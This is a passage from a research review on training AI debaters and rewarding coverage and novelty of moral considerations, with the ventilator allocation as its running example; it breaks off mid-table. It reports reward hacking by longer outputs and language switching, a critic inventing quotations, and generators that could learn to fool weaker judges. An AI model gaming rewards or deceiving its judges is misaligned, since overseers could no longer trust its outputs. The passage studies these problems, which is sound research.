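| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
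| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

The first critique raised the score a lot in some rows and not at all in others. On the programming and logic tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that it helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate failed, the judges tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. A critic can apparently make a weak judge less careful. On programming problems, the gpt-oss judge had verified the answer in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one.

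Rebuttals added very little. The full debate never beat the first critique by more than 0.02, and in one case it was 0.05 worse. On the three programming and logic pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99% of the time.

Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals could still be useful in training, which they did not test. Kenton and colleagues did test this, and a rebuttal from the generator brought no advantage with their normal judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, training with a rebuttal gave the best accuracy, followed by critique alone and then the baseline. The rebuttal round helped to train a better generator, but the arguments were poor and few people would want to read them. The critic made up quotations, and the generator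 answered in capital letters with accusations.

### Does the critic need training?

If a single critique provides most of the benefit, a trainer might get it from an ordinary model and train only the generator. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment examined this using best-of-*n* sampling as a substitute for training. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. They could then calculate what would happen if each player drew *n* samples and used the one that was best for it. The chance of picking the solution ranked *k*-th from the bottom among *N* is (*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*. For the top solution of 50, this rises from 2% with one draw to 18% with ten.

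On programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest when it saw no critique lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critique reversed this effect. Picking the most damaging critiques made no significant further difference. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the critic must train alongside the generator, after debates with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs. Neither result settles the question. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main tests and calls its own evidence inconclusive. Best-of-*n* also treats each problem separately, so it cannot show a generator learning one trick that beats a frozen critic on every problem. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that such tricks transfer easily between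 problems. When they trained on a fifth of the data, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did.

The judge's limits may also hold back better critics. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with access to the right answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. They suggest the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its decisions too noisy for the critic to learn from.

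### A protocol that did not train

Prover-estimator debate, which should protect against arguments whose flaws nobody can locate, has done worse in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained it on reading-comprehension questions with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator learned from its Brier score, the squared gap between its stated probability and the truth. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

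The estimator's scores fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate after training, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's guesses stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that exists in theory. They say that their failure does not refute the theory, but they call it structural and not merely a matter of scale. Their evidence that it is structural is thin. In the main experiment, the prover updated once every five iterations for at most 100 iterations, so it had no more than 20 updates. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the model that checked the final subclaims gave noisy answers. The experiment does show that a good equilibrium is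 of little use if the reward is too noisy to learn from, and a reward for coverage or novelty could fail for the same reason.

### Applying the results to value questions

These training experiments all used questions with known answers, and the gains were in how often a model or its judge answered correctly. They provide no evidence about maps of value questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or mere persuasion.

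Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress on such tasks with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. This could catch a generator that had learned to fool the weaker judge. But on the ventilator question, it would measure how well the generator agreed with the stronger judge's ethics, and that judge may be no better than the hospital committee at weighing years of life against equal worth.

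Kenton and colleagues also tried letting debates end in a draw, and in preliminary runs this worked no better than having no critic. This is only weak evidence against softer rewards, because a mathematics problem has a right answer, so a draw leaves open a question the judge could have settled.

The critic's task was also very different from what a map needs. Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, it had to find the single error that made the answer wrong, leave out minor issues and then stop. That is a sensible way to check a calculation, but on the ventilator question, a critic following it could stop after discrimination law and never mention trust in hospitals.

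## How can coverage of considerations be rewarded?

A critic that stops at the first decisive objection will leave most of the ventilator table unmentioned. Rewarding coverage would give debaters an incentive to discuss the other rows. To measure coverage, the trainer writes a reference set, a list of the considerations a good map should contain, and scores each map by how much of the list it includes.

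Suppose a debate on ventilators produces a map with years of life gained, equal worth and prognosis. These are three of the eight considerations in the table, so the map's plain coverage is 3/8, or 37.5%. They carry 10, 8 and 5 of the 40 points, so its weighted coverage is 23/40, or 57.5%. If *R* is the reference set, *M* is the set of considerations on the map and *w*ᵢ is the weight of consideration *i*, then

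plain coverage = |*M* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

weighted coverage = (sum of *w*ᵢ over *M* ∩ *R*) / (sum of *w*ᵢ over *R*).

Both are set functions. They depend on which considerations the map contains, and it makes no difference who raised them or how often.

Neither formula accounts for what else is on the map. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of methods for representing disagreement, therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of a response's points that are in the reference set, or |*M* ∩ *R*| / |*M*|. A map of 20 points that includes all eight considerations has full coverage but only 40% validity.

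### Diminishing returns

A single argument often covers more than one consideration. For example, a debater might say that a fit 70-year-old can have a better prognosis than a very sick 40-year-old, so a court could find an age rule discriminatory. This covers prognosis, worth 5 points, and discrimination law, worth 4. The argument adds 9 points to an empty map, 4 to a map that already has prognosis, and none to a map that has both.

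Functions that behave like this are called submodular. If map *A* is part of a larger map *B*, and *x* is an argument that is in neither, then

*f*(*A* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*B*).

A score with diminishing returns suits a map because the committee learns little from hearing the same point again, and the debater earns more by moving to a row nobody has mentioned. Debaters also don't have to plan the whole map in advance, because Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that repeatedly adding the argument that raises such a score most gets at least 63% of the best score possible with the same number of arguments.

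Some considerations in a map are more useful to a reader who has already seen others. Prognosis, for example, qualifies the argument from years of life, so it helps more after that argument. A coverage reward doesn't account for this, and it gives no credit for showing how considerations are connected. A trainer could add the connections to the reference set, but eight considerations form 28 pairs, and somebody would have to decide which pairs matter.

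### Lists from the public

Deciding what goes in the reference set is much harder than writing the formulas, because a consideration missing from the set earns no reward. One option is to ask the public which considerations to include.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,208 participants in the United States and 60 questions about politics, work, religion, family and other contested subjects. They call their benchmark OvertonBench, after the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable. Each participant answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. Participants wrote their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight language models represented them.

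An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model's answer covered a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 on average. The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, so a typical answer missed more than half of the viewpoints. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169.

On whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found three groups: 49 people who wanted strict rules, 8 who opposed regulation, and 3 who wanted regulation balanced against its economic impact. OpenAI's o4-mini covered only the group of 49 and Llama 4 Maverick covered only the group of 3, so both have a plain coverage of 1/3. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it gives o4-mini 0.82 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.05. Neither version is clearly better, because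 plain coverage lets the ratings of three people decide a third of the score, while weighted coverage lets a model ignore 11 of the 60 people and lose only 18% of its reward.

These viewpoints are also positions, and a map needs the reasons behind them. Of the 49 people who want strict rules, some may be worried about floods and others about asthma, and a response could satisfy them all without mentioning either. Surveys miss whatever the participants don't know. Most of the questions came from a set that Poole-Dayan and colleagues had screened to exclude those requiring specialised knowledge. If we asked the same people about ventilators, they might not mention discrimination law.

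Another benchmark, PluralEval, uses something closer to a list of reasons. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), it extracts individual opinions from natural crowd discussions, clusters them, and uses models to check which clusters a response expresses. This requires no survey, but the list can only include what people happened to say in those discussions.

### Can a model stand in for the survey?

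Training requires far more scores than a survey could provide. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's rating of an answer from what the participant had written and how they had rated other models' answers. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human scores on the 15 political questions.

That number is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from replacing one model's human ratings at a time, with the other seven models still scored by humans. If we instead rank all eight models by the predicted scores reported in the paper, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came seventh with human raters but first by predicted score. The human scores are close together, so small prediction errors can change the ranking. But reinforcement learning exploits small errors in a reward,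 and a model trained on these predictions might learn to imitate whatever earned Claude's answers higher predicted scores for representativeness than people gave them.

Gemini's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for assuming that each person would give the average of their other ratings. Gemini also needed those other ratings as examples, and a trainer wouldn't have them for a new question.

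### Lists from experts

Experts know of considerations that a public sample would miss. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, 53 people with a doctorate related to moral philosophy or equivalent experience wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, with at least 20 for each. A second expert reviewed every list. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying considerations, which is what a map needs. Most of the others concern the quality of the reasoning or the usefulness of the advice.

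Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for faults that a response should avoid. The score is the total weight of the positive criteria that a response meets and the negative criteria that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, ignoring signs throughout. On the ventilator question, we could add a criterion with a weight of −5 for claiming that older people are worth less, which raises the total to 45. The map with three considerations would then get 28/45 if it avoided the claim and 23/45 if it made it. Unlike validity, negative criteria penalise only faults that somebody has listed.

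A rubric for value questions should not favour one answer. *MoReBench* tested its rubrics for this by having experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, not a significant difference. This is encouraging for scoring a map of considerations, though an average over 30 cases could hide individual rubrics that favour one conclusion.

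Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, looked for considerations the experts had missed. They asked language models to write a rubric for each case, as the philosophers had. On 100 cases, the rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84 to 89% of the expert criteria by weight. When the same models answered the question instead, their answers met only 68 to 72%. Models can apparently list many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer, so training them for coverage may not require teaching them much ethics. Even the rubrics by Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81%. Either most of the expert criteria are easy to think of, or the model that checked for matches accepted loose ones.

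Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that appeared on only one side. They used 11 models and picked the 100 cases where the experts seemed to have the most points of their own. On average, a model's list had about 5.2 considerations missing from the experts' list, which had 2.3 missing from the model's. The size of the gap is uncertain because GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique, and its own lists had the most favourable ratio. Still, the experts had left out relevant considerations, even though each list had a reviewer.

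The wording of a list also matters. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the expert criteria broke *MoReBench*'s rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores on the same responses by 18.4 points on average. A model trained on the original rubrics would have been rewarded for some particular phrasings as well as for the moral points.

### Lists from models

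If models write such long lists, a trainer could pool the output of several models instead of using experts. This is cheap and works for any question. But the models learned from much of the same text and may overlook the same things. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' survey, the score is only 0.687 even when a viewpoint counts as covered if *any* of the eight models covered it. The models may have mentioned some of the remaining viewpoints, but too briefly for people to feel represented. The expert points that Zhu and Lazar's models missed are more direct evidence of gaps.

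Pooling also makes the standard circular. If every model in the pool misses a consideration, the trained model gets no reward for raising it and can score 100% on coverage without it. Models are probably best used to extend a list that people have started, with people checking the additions.

### Whose weights count?

Even if everyone accepts the eight considerations in the ventilator table, the weights can change which map scores higher. A map that includes years of life and a fair share of life gets 16 of the 40 points, while one that includes equal worth, discrimination law and trust in hospitals gets 15. If a committee member gave no weight to a fair share of life, the first map would get 10 of 34 points and the second would still get 15. Training would therefore favour a different map depending on which of these weights it used.

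Plain coverage has this problem too, because whoever writes the list decides how finely to divide it. Wu and Bodhwani point out that when every component has equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence without anyone changing their mind. If the panel split equal worth into two rows, one about dignity and one about equal rights, our map with three considerations could cover four of the nine rows. Its plain coverage would then rise from 37.5% to 44.4%. Its weighted coverage would stay at 57.5% if the two rows shared the original 8 points.

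Weighting by popularity suits a summary of public opinion, but it can undervalue an important consideration that few people think of. For example, perhaps only one member of the committee knows any discrimination law. Wu and Bodhwani say that protecting minorities, matching how common views are and helping the worst-served group may each call for different weights. They also found very little work on whose views a model should cover. Of the 29 papers that met their criteria for classification, only four dealt with covering a range of viewpoints, and none of those set separate standards for particular countries or social groups.

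A trainer could calculate a map's coverage with each committee member's weights and use the lowest result as the reward, so that debaters couldn't entirely ignore any member's concerns. But this rule does not have diminishing returns. If one member cares only about years of life and another only about equal worth, the reward stays at zero when debaters add the first of these considerations and rises only when they add the second.

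### A model trained for coverage

The closest experiment to this kind of reward is in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), which trained a single model without any debate. Its method, OP-GRPO, uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

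Fu and colleagues took their references from ValuePrism, a dataset of about 218,000 values, rights and duties that bear on some 31,000 social situations. A language model generated these perspectives, and people later reviewed them. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and had a language model add more, so that every situation had at least five. They call the result "human reference perspectives", although machines wrote them and people checked the original set. They acknowledge that the data may be biased towards the values of majority groups.

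The model first learned from examples to write its perspectives as a list, one per line, followed by a summary for the user. The coverage reward used only the list. Another model measured how similar each sentence in the list was to each reference, and an algorithm paired sentences with references. The table shows how this might work with two of our considerations, using invented similarities.

| Sentence in the response | Years of life gained | A fair share of life |
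|---|---|---|
| Younger patients usually have more years ahead | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Older patients have already had years that the young would lose | 0.79 | 0.76 |

If we match each sentence to its most similar reference, both sentences match years of life, and the response gets no credit for a fair share of life. Fu and colleagues avoid this by matching sentences to references one to one. Their algorithm pairs a sentence with a reference only if each is the other's best match and their similarity is above a threshold (0.70 in their best-performing setup). It then removes that pair and repeats the search with the rest. Here it pairs the first sentence with years of life, so the second can match a fair share of life. The algorithm also masks frequent words from the question, because they make every sentence look similar.

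One-to-one matching can also give credit by mistake. If the second sentence merely repeated that the young have more to gain, it might have a similarity of 0.85 with years of life and 0.72 with a fair share of life. If the first sentence was already matched to years of life, the repetition would count as covering a fair share of life.

Fu and colleagues tested the matcher on hand-written paraphrases of the references. It matched every sentence correctly in 94% of test cases, compared with 82% for the best language-model judge they tried, and took about a sixteenth of the time. These paraphrases are probably easier to match than sentences a model writes itself.

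If a response contains *K* perspectives that form *u* distinct clusters, and the algorithm matches *c* of the *m* references, then

coverage = *c*/*m*, uniqueness = *u*/*K*, and reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format.

The format part is worth up to 0.2. In training, Fu and colleagues raised the coverage and uniqueness parts in steps up to those maximum values. Ignoring the steps, a response with six perspectives, two of them near-duplicates, that matches four of eight references earns 0.75 for coverage and 0.25 for uniqueness. The reward has no term for validity, so a model can pad its response with irrelevant perspectives that match no reference without lowering its reward, as long as each differs from the others.

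### What the training achieved

To test the models, Fu and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate the probability that a response implied each reference perspective. The table shows the average of this probability over the test questions, multiplied by 100, and the percentage of questions on which it was above 0.33. Fu and colleagues told the untrained models to give several perspectives, while the trained models did so without being told.

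| Model | Untrained: average | Untrained: above 0.33 | Trained: average | Trained: above 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 24.5% | 43.9 | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 31.5% | 46.7 | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 19.7% | 45.6 | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 25.6% | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.0 | 47.3% | – | – |

The trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also beat the 39.2 average of Modular Pluralism, a system that combines several models tuned on different communities' writing. All three trained models made large gains. Their summaries also kept improving, even though the coverage reward was calculated only from the lists. This is useful for a map because a trainer could score a rigid list and still give the committee a readable summary.

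The comparison favours the trained models because they were trained on thousands of perspectives from the same dataset as the test, so they had learned the style of its references as well as how to cover more views. Fu and colleagues report that the models also did well on questions from OvertonBench, which makes it less likely that they had only learned a style. Even the best model had plenty of room for improvement, and its average score fell from 54.6 on questions with five references to 42.3 on those with ten.

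The results depended heavily on the quality of the matcher. With the full method, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 54.6 on questions with five references. The average fell to 42.0 when Fu and colleagues used a similarity model they had not tuned for the task, and to 30.1 when they also dropped one-to-one matching. The untrained model had scored 33.2 on these questions when asked for several perspectives, so training with the weakest matcher did no better than prompting.

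Fu and colleagues also varied the ratio of coverage to uniqueness in the reward, which was usually 5 to 1. Ratios of 3 to 1 and 1 to 1 raised uniqueness by only 1 or 2% and substantially reduced coverage. With no uniqueness reward, coverage largely held up, but the perspectives became much more repetitive. The responses also kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, whereas their length levelled off with the uniqueness reward. Fu and colleagues describe this growth as reward hacking, since the model was writing more in order to hit more references. The debate critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments also wrote longer and longer messages until they set a word limit. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, adding the uniqueness reward was enough to limit length, at least for models of this size.

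The list matters even when a trainer tries to keep the answers varied. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2026 paper, used *MoReBench* rubrics as a reward to compare ordinary reinforcement learning methods with one designed to preserve a variety of good answers. The ordinary methods did as well or better, and the high-reward answers were more alike than one would expect for moral questions. This could be harmless for a map, because the variety should be inside each answer. But if the answers all converge on what the rubric contains, they will also miss the same considerations.

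### Points that nobody listed

The ventilator table omits how long each patient would need the machine. If one patient needs it for four days and another for three weeks, the hospital could treat five patients like the first in the time it takes to treat the second. A debater who made this point would help the committee more than one who mentioned the burden on staff, but would receive no coverage reward for it. If the reward included validity, making the point would even lower the debater's reward, because adding it to our map with three considerations reduces validity from 100% to 75%.

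This is the main objection to rewarding coverage of a fixed list, and it has no complete answer. One reply is that the lists don't need to be perfect, because a model trained on thousands of questions might learn a general habit of looking for considerations on all sides, and so find points that no list contained. OP-GRPO's results on new questions support this to some extent. But Fu and colleagues scored those answers against reference perspectives or people's sense of being represented, and neither test separately measures whether an answer includes good points missing from the lists.

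Broader criteria would sometimes help. For example, "Considers how to save the most people with the available machines" would reward the point about treatment time even if its writer hadn't thought of it. But it would also reward a debater who said only that the hospital should save as many people as it can.

Merging lists from different sources leaves fewer gaps, and the overlap between the lists helps estimate how many remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. Suppose a panel lists 8 considerations and a group of models lists 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 8 × 10 / 6, or about 13, and the two lists together contain 12, so about one is missing. This estimate assumes the lists are independent. Models learn from human writing and tend to miss what people miss, so the true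 total is probably higher.

A trainer could also keep the reference set open. Whenever a map contained a point that matched nothing in the set, a panel would decide whether to add it. This would fix the ventilator table as soon as a debater mentioned treatment time, though the trainer would have to rescore the earlier maps, since our example would now cover three considerations out of nine. It would also take a lot of expert time. And the panel can only review points that debaters make. As Wu and Bodhwani note, training cannot recover options that nobody elicited, and a debater that earns nothing for an unlisted point has little reason to raise one.

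## How can novel arguments be rewarded?

A novelty reward could credit the debater who raises treatment time, which a fixed reference set leaves out. But an argument can be new in three senses. It can be new to the transcript, because neither debater has made it yet, new to the reference set, because nobody put it on the list, or new to the reader. Discrimination law is on our list, and it might surprise some of the doctors on the committee, but not the hospital's lawyer. Treatment time is not on the list, though any intensive-care nurse could have mentioned it.

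### Who gets the credit?

If a trainer rewards only listed considerations, being new to the transcript is the same as adding coverage. Each argument's reward is then the weight it adds to the map. Over a whole debate, these rewards add up to the weight of the final map, so this method favours the same maps as a coverage reward and changes only how the points are divided between the debaters.

Suppose debater A names years of life gained (10 points) and equal worth (8), while B names equal worth and a fair share of life (6), for 24 points in total. If the first debater to name an argument gets the credit and A speaks first, A gets 18 points and B gets only 6, because A has already named equal worth. If B speaks first, B gets 14 and A gets 10. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing joint earnings that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages each debater's credit over all possible orders. A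 trainer could also reward each debater with the points that would be lost without its contribution.

| Rule | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By order, A first | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| By order, B first | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Shapley value | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Loss without the debater | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The Shapley value rewards repetition, even though it looks fairest. If B hears A's opening and then repeats the argument about years of life, B gets half of that argument's 10 points. Raising discrimination law would earn B only 4. Under credit by order, the repetition earns nothing, so B has to find something new. The Shapley value makes more sense when both debaters write at the same time and can't copy each other.

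Crediting whoever names a consideration first gives the first speaker an advantage. If each debater may name two considerations, the first can take 18 points, and the second can get at most 11. This matters less in training with GRPO, where a second speaker's response is compared only with other responses to the same opening, so the first speaker's advantage cancels out. A worse problem is that the first speaker has an incentive to name every consideration it can think of in a few words each, before the opponent can claim any. Limiting the number of considerations per turn would help.

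Rewarding each debater for the value the map would lose without them also removes the reward for repetition, but the original speaker loses their reward too. If B repeats A's point equally well, the map would still contain it without A, so A gets nothing for raising it.

### Arguments that are on no list

Some reward for novelty seems necessary, because language models tend to make the same arguments. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five language models. About 65% of the human essays' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The 3.4% figure probably exaggerates the difference, because it uses one representative argument per model and so ignores variety between a model's own essays.

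When Kim and colleagues asked the models for diverse essays, 82% of Gemini's main arguments were unique, a higher share than for humans, but its essays covered only 55% of the distinct human arguments. Across the models, between 40% and 52% of the main arguments in the diverse essays matched no human argument from the same debate. For example, in a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, one model argued that sterilisation gets in the way of authentic human connection.

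A reward for distance from the reference set would go to that argument as readily as to treatment time. The argument might be a good one, since only about five people wrote in each debate and a larger group might have thought of it. Distance doesn't measure whether an unlisted point matters, so somebody still has to decide.

Rewarding arguments that are new to the reader better fits the purpose of a map. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes NoveltyBench, a benchmark for varied answers that defines whether two answers differ from the standpoint of a user who has already seen one of them. For the ventilator question, a trainer could ask committee members to write down the considerations they know, then reward debaters for relevant ones the members missed. But the same map would get a different score from each reader. A debater might also leave out equal worth because every member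 already knows it, which would make the map badly incomplete.

### New ideas and new wording

Whichever sense of novelty a trainer chooses, they need a way to tell whether two arguments are the same. Comparing their wording is the simplest method and the easiest to fool. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried rewarding responses for four-word sequences that appeared in none of the other responses. On mathematics problems, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or reflecting on how difficult the problem was.

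Embeddings represent each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) uses them to measure repetition. It splits each turn into one to four arguments, finds each argument's highest similarity to any argument from an earlier turn, and averages the results. Subtracting this average from 1 would give a novelty score for the turn.

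However, similar language can express different arguments. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by matching sentences to references one to one. Embeddings can also miss repetition. For example, "A fit 70-year-old may outlive a sick 40-year-old" and "date of birth is a poor guide to survival" share almost no words, but both are about prognosis, and an embedding could easily count the second as new.

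Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, propose comparing premises and conclusions instead. Their similarity score is

σ × (shared premises / all premises) + (1 − σ) × (shared consequences / all consequences),

where the consequences are statements that follow from the two conclusions, and σ is between 0 and 1. Suppose one argument rejects an age rule because age predicts survival badly and ventilators should go to those likely to survive. Another rejects it because the rule is unlawful and hospitals must obey the law. They share a conclusion but no premises, so with σ = 0.5 their similarity is 0.5. A rewording of the first argument would have a similarity of 1 with the original. For a map, σ should be close to 1, since many different considerations support the same conclusion.

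A language model has to extract the premises, and people often leave some unstated, so wording can still affect the score. Heldring and Torres found that their method beat standard embeddings on a classification task, but that result doesn't directly show how well the method would detect a repeated argument.

Another option is to train a classifier on human judgments. NoveltyBench collected human labels for 1,100 pairs of answers, marking each pair as equivalent or different, and used 1,000 of these to train a model that sorts answers into groups. Grouping works badly when one argument covers two considerations. If a debater says that a court could find an age rule discriminatory because age predicts survival poorly, the classifier might match this to both an argument about prognosis and an argument about discrimination law, and put all three in one group.

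Kim and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label pairs of arguments as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. When they merged these labels into two, the model's labels matched those of each of two human annotators on 93% of pairs. With all four labels, the figures were 69% and 63%. The annotators also agreed with each other less often when using all four labels, so part of the difficulty is that the boundary between arguments isn't always clear to people.

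This may be the most practical measure, but the essays it compared came from models not trained to pass it. If the judge mistook 7% of rewordings for new arguments, and its mistakes were independent, a debater who submitted ten rewordings would have about an even chance of getting at least one accepted as new.

### Robots in a maze

The idea of rewarding novelty for its own sake comes partly from evolutionary computation, in which programs improve through random changes and selection. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. When they selected the controllers that brought the robot nearest the goal, the robot got stuck in the dead ends and only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze, compared with 4 when they selected at random.

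Lehman and Stanley then ignored the goal and selected robots that finished somewhere new. They measured a robot's novelty by its average distance from the *k* nearest finishing points, taken from the current robots and an archive of earlier ones:

novelty(*x*) = (dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)) / *k*.

This method, novelty search, solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. Once the robots had visited the dead ends, they could score well only by going elsewhere, which eventually took them to the goal.

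Rewarding debaters based on a verdict can create similar dead ends. The first clumsy version of the argument from treatment time might lose to a polished argument about years of life, and training would discourage it before any debater learned to make it well. A reward for novelty would encourage debaters to keep trying it.

But novelty search depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, it solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always reach somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction. Selecting for distance to the goal did no better, with 2 of 100. Debaters have a similar problem because there is no limit to the subjects they can raise, so they can always find a new but irrelevant point, such as hospital parking or the colour of the ventilators.

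The results also depended on how novelty was measured. Novelty search still worked when Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a grid and treated all finishing points in a square as the same, although it took about three times as long with a four-by-four grid. When they treated all points at the same distance from the goal as the same, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. If this carries over to debate, a coarse measure of novelty may be good enough provided it groups similar arguments together, but it would be a mistake to group arguments because a judge gave them the same score.

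Later researchers combined novelty with performance in quality-diversity methods. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) describes one that compares each solution's performance only with that of similar solutions, so an argument about the law would compete only with other legal arguments. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019) includes MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviours into bins and looks for the best solution in each. This is close to a map with one bin for each row of our table, and it shares the table's weakness because treatment time has no bin.

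### Training for quality and variety together

Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, used a classifier to find which ones meant the same thing, and multiplied each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differed from it in meaning. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judged the answers, and the last column is the average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

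| Reward | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality × new four-word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 |
| Quality + difference in meaning | 53.2% | 5.23 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Training for quality alone cut the number of distinct answers by more than half. Rewarding differences in meaning as well prevented this, and the answers also got better. Adding the quality and difference scores worked nearly as well as multiplying them, but multiplication has an advantage for debate because an argument with zero quality gets no reward, however unusual it is.

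Li and colleagues wanted variety between responses, but a map needs variety within a single response. Suppose each response makes one argument, and we measure quality by our weights. Seven of the eight responses argue from equal worth and one from trust in hospitals. Each of the seven differs from only one of the other seven responses, so it earns 8 × 1/7, or about 1.1. The response about trust differs from all seven others, so it earns its full weight of 3. Training would therefore make equal worth less common, even though every map should include it.

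*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a stricter gate, giving a response a diversity reward only if its quality passes a threshold. The threshold is the lowest score among five answers by the original model, plus an adjustable fraction of the gap between their best and average scores. During training, one model answers each prompt in six numbered roles. The diversity reward for each response is its embedding distance to the most similar of the other five, so one unusual response can't make up for five identical ones. The method also penalizes excessive length and switching languages. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different ones, 122% more than before training. Without a role number, it gives a single ordinary answer.

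The gate is only as reliable as the evaluator that judges quality. Kim and colleagues report that evaluators designed to reflect human preferences favour common arguments, so such an evaluator could reject the arguments that the novelty reward was meant to encourage. A better gate for debate might test only whether an argument is relevant to the question, and leave the debaters to dispute its strength.

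### Do moral answers need variety?

*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, the ICML 2026 study that used *MoReBench* rubrics as a reward, casts doubt on rewarding variety at all. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. It compares four methods that seek the highest reward with FlowRL, which tries to produce each answer with a probability proportional to exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward. With *β* = 10, an answer scoring 0.7 should be about 2.7 times as likely as one scoring 0.6. The table shows average scores on everyday dilemmas and on questions that require reasoning within a given moral theory.

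| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B | Dilemmas, Llama 3.1 8B | Theories, Qwen2.5-7B | Theories, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
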